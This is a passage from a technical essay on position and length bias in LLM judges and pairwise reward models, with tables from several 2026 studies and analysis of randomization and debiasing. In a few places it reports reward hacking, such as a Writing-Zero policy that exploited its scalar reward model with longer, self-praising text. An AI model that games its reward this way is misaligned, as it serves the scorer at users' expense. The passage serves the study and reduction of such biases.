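Their answers were also fairly short. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that MT-Bench answers average 194 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The paper introduces LongJudgeBench, which tests AI judges on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, surveys and medical reviews. In two of its six datasets, the judge compares a pair of texts, and Chen and colleagues ran the swap test on both. The table shows how often each judge picked the same position both times.

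| Judge | Creative writing (about 3,500 tokens) | Medical reviews (about 4,800 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

Some of these rates are very high for 2025 and 2026 models. Two of the judges also appear in Mikhailov and colleagues' study, where answers averaged at most a few hundred words. GPT-4o-mini followed position in 29% of comparisons in that study and Qwen3-32B in 11%, so both followed position more often on the long texts. This is consistent with position bias growing with length, but the comparison is weak because Mikhailov and colleagues let judges call a tie, which hides some conflicts, and because judging a story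 is a different task from judging a short factual answer. Chen and colleagues don't break down the swap results by length.

Chen and colleagues do break down accuracy by length, splitting each dataset into quarters for four of the stronger judges. Accuracy fell with length on three datasets, which covered research reports, scientific surveys and worked reasoning. On a second set of research reports, it was highest in the second quarter. Neither dataset of pairs showed a decline, and on creative writing some judges were more accurate on the longer pieces. They conclude that the effect depends on the task and that "longer is worse" is too simple. For pairs, they used the average length of the two texts and averaged accuracy over both orders, so these results can't show whether a judge treats a long second text differently from a long first one.

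### Judges that favor the longer answer

Mikhailov and colleagues come closer to measuring the half-difference. They counted how often a judge chose the longer answer, averaged over both orders, and compared this with human annotators' choices on the same pairs. Averaging removes any bonus that is the same in both orders.

On average, the twelve judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and the annotators chose it 60.2% of the time. On overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer 0.2 percentage points less often than the annotators when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, and 9.1 points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. When the annotators called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

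So the length preference of AI judges is the opposite of the one in the skimming example. Length alone can raise their scores even when there is no second text to compare. Chen and colleagues describe a 12,000-token report that devoted only a few sentences to the user's question. Qwen3-Max, scoring the report by itself, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

It's less clear whether position bias adds to this preference. If a long answer impressed judges most when it came first, the judges that favor the first position most should also favor length most. Among the nine judges that usually returned a usable verdict, the two preferences have a correlation of about 0.7, calculated from the published tables. But nine judges is a small sample, and weaker models may be worse in both respects. A judge can also favor length without favoring a position: Claude Sonnet 4 had no net lean toward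 either position but still exceeded the annotators' preference for longer answers by 6.6 points. For a reward model the cause doesn't matter, because both effects enter the half-difference and randomization removes neither.

The annotators are also an imperfect standard. Those working in Hindi chose the longer answer 77% of the time, compared with 53% for those working in Norwegian. The longer Hindi answers may have been better, or the Hindi annotators may have liked length more than the Norwegian ones did. Mikhailov and colleagues note that length and content vary together.

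### Votes from people

There is less evidence on human judges. Zhang and colleagues analyzed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Winning answers averaged 191.6 words and losing ones 159.8, so winners were about 20% longer. This rules out a strong overall penalty on length, but not a smaller penalty from skimming, because a real preference for detail could outweigh it. Zhang and colleagues labeled the answers in each vote as preferred or unpreferred before counting, which discarded the side each was on.

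Mikhailov and colleagues report how often annotators chose the answer labeled A and how often they chose the longer one, but they don't report the two jointly. NVIDIA's papers on the HelpSteer datasets don't break down position bias by length. The closest hint of a link is that the HelpSteer3 code annotators, who had the longest answers to read, leaned toward Response 1. Skimming long second answers could explain this, but so might several other causes.

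These studies therefore don't establish the size or direction of any interaction between position and length in people. The released HelpSteer2-Preference labels may provide part of the answer, because they would let anyone calculate how far annotators lean toward one position when both answers are short and when both are long. If the lean doesn't change, the two readers in the table whose bias grows with the length of both answers become unlikely. Uneven placement of stronger models could distort the result, though. Chatbot Arena votes would be a better source if the records show which side each answer appeared on and the website assigned the sides at random.

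### Why a small leftover matters

A penalty of 0.27 is small compared with the difference between a good answer and a bad one, but reward models easily learn weak, consistent signals, and training then exaggerates them. Zhang and colleagues showed both effects with formatting.

The researchers started from UltraFeedback, keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality and removing those that contained the format being tested. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses were identical except for bold text or a list, always labeling the formatted version as better. They trained a reward model on this mixture and tested how often it preferred the formatted version in new matched pairs. A model with no preference for formatting would choose it half the time.

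| Share of added pairs | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The initial selection left 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. In the skimming example, short answers win 56.6% of votes and long ones 43.4%, a net lead of about 13 votes per 100. At that rate, short answers would lead by 500 votes after roughly 3,800 comparisons between equally good long and short answers, and ordinary preference datasets are much larger than that.

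The comparison overstates the danger in one respect. Zhang and colleagues had removed the format from the rest of the data, so nothing contradicted the added pairs. But nearly every ordinary pair differs in length, and the model learns about length from all of them. Skimming would shift what it learns by a fixed amount without overriding the other evidence.

Filtering is also a poor remedy. The reward model preferred bold text 57.5% of the time even though its training pairs contained none, so the preference must have come from elsewhere, probably the language model it was built on. Dropping every pair with unequal lengths would discard most of the data and might leave a similar length preference. Correcting some biases can also miss others or make them worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, OffsetBias, a reward model that other researchers fine-tuned on data designed to remove several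 biases, still preferred bold text in 77.5% of matched pairs, down from 95.5% for the model it started from. Its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Picking the highest-scoring of many answers amplifies a small bias because the winner comes from the extreme of the distribution. The effect is stronger when the answers are similar in quality. Suppose half of a language model's answers are long, long and short answers are equally good on average, and the reward model deducts 0.3 for length. If the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1, picking the highest-scoring of 16 returns a long answer 37% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it returns a long answer only 14% of the time.

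Training can lower the share of long answers more than selection can. In the ideal case of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of $\beta = 1$, a learned gap of 0.27 lowers that share from 50% to 43%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same gap lowers it to about 7%. Zhang and colleagues used an initial $\beta$ of 0.01 in their reinforcement learning.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write five answers to each prompt, had a reward model choose the best and the worst, and trained the language model on those pairs with DPO. The language model already used bold text and lists heavily, and after training it used them more, whichever of four reward models had chosen the answers, including the one without added pairs. They report that best-of-N sampling also exploits such preferences, and explain that a language model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve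 its content. It can change the length of its answers just as easily as their formatting.

A developer could cancel the penalty by adding 0.1 per 100 words to every score. This would be right if annotators skim, but if they really prefer short answers, it would train the language model to write longer answers than they want. Annotators would vote the same way on the mixed pairs in either case, so the developer could not tell from those votes whether the correction is right.

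## Pairwise reward models whose own verdicts depend on order

In the cases so far, position bias reached the reward model through its training labels. A pairwise reward model can also have a position bias itself. If a developer uses such a model in reinforcement learning, the bias affects every comparison throughout the language model's training, whereas AI judges that label a dataset introduce it once.

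### Turning verdicts into rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, but a pairwise reward model only picks the better of two responses. Developers get the number by comparing each new response with a reference response to the same prompt. The usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the language model write a group of responses to one prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

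*Writing-Zero*, a project on creative writing in Chinese, picks the reference at random from the group. The reward model writes a critique and scores both responses from 0 to 10. A response earns +1 if it outscores the reference and −1 otherwise, and training uses these rewards without subtracting the group average.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use a different reference, the response that the language model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. In their system, Rubric-ARM, one model writes a list of criteria for the prompt and another judges two responses against the list. The judge compares each new response with the reference in both orders, and the reward is the fraction of the two verdicts that favor the new response (0, ½ or 1).

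A fixed order does less harm here than in labeling. Suppose the reward model has a constant bias toward the first slot and compares every response in a group with the same reference, always reading the new response first. Each response then gets the same bonus, so a better response still wins more often than a worse one, and subtracting the group average removes most of the bonus.

*Writing-Zero* is more vulnerable to order bias because its method relies on wins and losses balancing out across the group. Its reward formula doesn't specify which response comes first. If the new response always came first and the bias were $b = 2$, a response as good as the reference would win 88% of the time and earn 0.76 on average instead of 0. The method also discards a prompt when the verdicts in its group are too lopsided, which for 16 responses means a sum above 9 or below −9. If all 16 responses were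 as good as the reference, the bias alone would make the method discard about three quarters of groups. With a new random order for each comparison, it would discard about 2%.

### What a random order costs

Randomizing the order at each call averages out the position effect over many comparisons, but it adds noise to each one. Suppose stories that simply end are better than the reference by 0.5, while stories that end with a paragraph praising themselves are only as good as the reference. With $b = 2$ and a random order, stories that simply end win 55% of their comparisons, against 62% with an unbiased reward model. The table shows roughly how many calls to the reward model are needed before their win rate is two standard errors above 50%. It assumes independent errors in each call and ignores the noise in the group average.

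| Order of the pair, b = 2 | Calls per response | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any order, unbiased reward model | 1 | 70 |
| Random for each response | 1 | 350 |
| Both orders, averaged | 2 | 150 |
| Random for each group, same slot for all its responses | 1 | 150 |

Comparing each response in both orders is more efficient than comparing twice as many responses in random order, because it puts each response in the favored position exactly once. Drawing one order for the whole group is equally efficient per call, but it helps only if the developer subtracts the group average, which removes the bonus the responses share. The advice for human labels is different, because judges who all see a pair in the same order make the same mistake. Neither *Writing-Zero* nor the work on Rubric-ARM tests a shared order.

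The extra noise slows training but doesn't push it in the wrong direction. A wrong verdict nudges the language model slightly toward a worse kind of answer, and later verdicts on similar answers push it back. *Writing-Zero* gives some idea of how much error training can tolerate. Its reward model agreed with human preferences on only 57.5% and 54.8% of the pairs in two in-house writing tests, where guessing would score 50%. The language model trained on its verdicts still improved from 1.23 to 3.84 on an in-house writing benchmark. A scalar reward model was more accurate on the same pairs, at 64.7% and 62.8%, but the language model trained on it reached only 2.83.

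That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the two runs also used different training algorithms and the scalar run learned to exploit its reward model. The scalar run's responses were about 45% longer and contained seven times as much text explaining their own merits. The pairwise model also did much better on easier material, scoring 87.4% on RewardBench, and the responses in a group probably differ enough early in training to be easy to judge. When the developers repeated the comparison from a stronger starting model, human evaluators preferred the pairwise version in 28 cases and the scalar version in 18, with 120 ties, a difference that chance could easily produce.

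### How the reward model in Writing-Zero lost its lean

*Writing-Zero* first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs of texts in both orders and kept the 500 pairs on which it agreed with the human label both times. It then fine-tuned a language model on these judgments to serve as the reward model, with each pair in both orders so that neither position won more often. Claude had leaned toward the first response, but the fine-tuned model favored the later one. Balanced training data therefore doesn't guarantee balanced verdicts, at least with only 1,000 examples. The bias may have come from the underlying language model, but the paper doesn't trace its source.

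In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for scoring the human-preferred response higher. The preferred response came first in half of the pairs, so favoring either position made more verdicts wrong than it made right. During training, the share of verdicts favoring the first response moved toward 50% without any special correction.

The share of verdicts favoring the first response still swung from batch to batch. To steady it, the developers weighted the training signal for correct verdicts based on how verdicts in the batch split between first and second responses. If the model favored the first response in 60 of 100 verdicts, correct verdicts for a first response counted 0.8 times as much as usual, and those for a second response counted 1.2 times as much. Charts in the paper show visibly smaller swings with this weighting, but the paper gives no figures.

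The variance would approach zero, as the developers expected, only if the reward model made almost no mistakes. Even an unbiased model that is right 57.5% of the time would favor the first response in about 45 to 55 of 100 balanced pairs by chance. The weighting can remove only the variance caused by changes in the model's position bias between updates. The paper doesn't test whether the steadier reward model trains a better writing model.

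A model that picks each slot 50% of the time can still change many of its verdicts when the order is swapped, as Qwen3-32B did in *PRIMEAPE*. *Writing-Zero* reports how often its reward model picks each slot but doesn't report a swap test, so that model could have the same problem.

### Accuracy in one order and in the other

Xu and colleagues tested five pairwise reward models on six benchmarks, with the paired responses in the dataset's original order, in reverse order, and in an order chosen at random for each pair. The table shows accuracy on PPE-IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest of the three results, averaged over all six benchmarks.

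| Reward model | One fixed order | The reverse order | Random order | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 4.6 points |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 51.0% | 6.2 points |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 1.3 points |

RRM-7B's 46.2-point gap also implies that the benchmark puts the correct response in one position much more often than in the other. If the correct response came first in half of the pairs, flipping them all would barely change the accuracy of even a very biased model, because the bias would help as many pairs as it hurt.

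When the correct response always occupied the same slot, RRM-7B chose its favored slot about 73% of the time. Under the shift model, this corresponds to a bias of $b = 1$ and an average quality gap of only 0.14 in favor of the correct response. Without the bias, RRM-7B would have been right about 53% of the time. Under the lapse model, it would have been right about 55% of the time on the pairs that it judged by content. Randomizing the order brings its accuracy to 51%, which reflects that RRM-7B could hardly tell good responses from bad ones on these pairs in any order. A developer who had tested it only in the favorable order would have seen 75.8% and might have chosen it as a reward model.

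Rubric-ARM's accuracy barely depends on the order. Xu and colleagues randomized the order of the responses while training its judge and credit this for the low bias. But they don't report a version trained on a fixed order, so other parts of the design may also have contributed. Rubric-RM, an earlier model that also judges against a list of criteria but wasn't trained with the same reinforcement learning, already had a spread of only 2.5 points. Some of the spread in the table is also noise. On one benchmark, RRM-7B scored higher with random order than with either fixed order, which order alone can't explain.

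A model can be equally accurate in both orders and still change many of its verdicts when the responses are swapped. Rubric-ARM was right on 71.8% of the PPE-IFEval pairs in one order and 71.0% in the other. A model could get these figures by changing its verdict on 1% of the pairs, or by changing it on 57% and being right on about half of those in each order, and only a swap test can distinguish the two cases.

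### Swap scores for a video reward model

*AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a swap test for reward models that compare the visual quality of videos. AesRM-Base gives its verdict directly, while AesRM-CoT first writes out its reasoning on 15 criteria. The table shows how often each model preferred the same slot after the two videos swapped places, so lower is better.

| Reward model | AesVideo-Bench | GenAI-Bench |
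|---|---|---|
| UniRM, an existing general model | 29.9% | 10.4% |
| AesRM-Base | 16.4% | 10.5% |
| AesRM-CoT | 21.1% | 10.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the AesRM scores as consistently below 20%, which isn't true of AesRM-CoT on their own benchmark. On GenAI-Bench, which other researchers built, neither version improves on UniRM. Writing out the reasoning didn't reduce the bias, but an early training stage that taught the model to recognize basic features such as exposure and composition lowered it by about 6 points. This fits the shift model, in which position matters less to a judge that perceives a larger difference between the two videos.

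When a model's verdict on a pair changes with the order, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair adds half an error on average. AesRM-Base is wrong on about 31% of the pairs in AesVideo-Bench. If its accuracy is similar in both orders, about 8 of those 31 percentage points come from pairs whose verdict changes with the order. The benchmark may understate the problem for reinforcement learning, because it pairs the best and worst of four videos for each prompt, while a group of responses from one language model contains many closer pairs.

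Randomizing the order during training therefore protects against a net preference for one slot, but many close verdicts may still change with the order. It also doesn't remove a position bias that depends on the text. If the reward model underrates long responses in the second slot, averaging over both orders leaves a small penalty on length, just as it does with human labels. The language model can then raise its reward by writing less, even though it can't choose its slot.

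Asking the reward model for verdicts in both orders during training reduces the noise but not the part of the bias that depends on the text. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a language model trained on Rubric-ARM's averaged verdicts scored 55.4 on a combined benchmark, compared with 52.3 for one trained on RM-R1's verdicts and 46.8 before training. They didn't run Rubric-ARM with a single order, so the result doesn't show how much the second call contributed. They also trained language models with DPO, keeping only the pairs on which Rubric-ARM gave the same verdict in both orders. As with AI labelers, this removes many of the close pairs.

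### Many small updates and one choice

Randomizing the order works in reinforcement learning because each verdict has only a small effect and errors in opposite directions cancel. When a developer uses verdicts to pick answers for users, errors don't cancel, because giving one user the better answer doesn't make up for giving another the worse one.

For the gap of 1 and the bias of $b = 2$ used earlier, a single verdict in a random order is right 61% of the time instead of the 73% it would reach without the bias, so about 390 of 1,000 users get the worse answer instead of 270. Asking in both orders and tossing a coin when the verdicts conflict is also right 61% of the time. Conflicting verdicts favor different answers, so tossing a coin is the same as picking one of the two verdicts at random. The second call is useful only if the developer has a better way to settle conflicts, such as a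 separate scalar reward model or the reward model's own probabilities. In this example, the verdicts conflict for 71% of the pairs.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) measured how often order changes which answer ranks first, but they varied the order of the scoring options rather than the order of two responses. Their judges scored one response at a time by choosing from a list of five scores, each with a description. In one condition, the judge always saw the scores listed from 1 to 5. In the other, the researchers averaged its choices over ten orders in which each score appeared twice in every position. They then ranked four responses to each prompt by their scores.

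Across six judges and three datasets, the top response differed between the two conditions on 15% to 41% of prompts. GPT-OSS-120B chose all five positions in the list almost equally often, but its top response still differed on 21%, 36% and 38% of prompts in the three datasets. GPT-OSS-20B clearly preferred the first position, yet it had the lowest rate, 15%, on one dataset. So the changes don't come mainly from a judge's overall preference for certain positions. The order affects individual scores even when the effects balance out across the dataset, and a small change in one score can change the winner when several responses are close.

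Part of the 15% to 41% could be changes between responses that the judge had rated equal. A judge that chooses among five whole numbers will often give the same score to two of the four responses, and averaging over ten orders breaks such ties. The study also doesn't test whether the new top response was better, but scores averaged over the ten orders matched human ratings better than fixed-order scores in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for the judges with strong biases, and were never significantly worse.

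When a developer uses a judge to pick the best of several answers, a single random order prevents the judge from favoring the same place every time, but each pick still depends on the order that happened to come up. Averaging over several orders makes the pick more stable. In this study, three orders captured about 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five captured 87%. Asking ten times in the same order captured only 8%, because the judge mostly repeated itself. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on its bias.

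### Position inside the text

A scalar reward model can't favor a response for its slot in a pair, but it can still favor an option because of where it appears in a list inside the prompt.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports this bias in scalar reward models, in both multiple-choice questions and free-form text. The paper studied five models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. For example, suppose a prompt lists four possible causes of a car fault and asks for the most likely one. A reward model with this bias might score a response that names the first cause higher than one that names the third, even if the third is correct.

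Randomizing the order of the two responses has no effect on this bias, because the response that names the first cause gets its bonus in either slot. The bias is a preference for a feature of the text, so training can amplify it just as it can amplify a preference for length. Fein and colleagues mention position bias among the language model behaviors that may come from exploiting flawed reward models. To address this bias in the data, a developer would have to shuffle the options inside the prompt so that the correct one appears equally often in each place.

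Fein and colleagues instead correct a reward model after training. They average the model's internal activations over each of two sets of examples that differ in the unwanted feature, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction that represents the feature. They then remove that direction from the activations before the model computes its score. This reduced biases related to position, length and expressions of uncertainty without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked much less well on the tendency to reward agreement with the user and on preferences for the style of particular language models, which a single direction doesn't capture.
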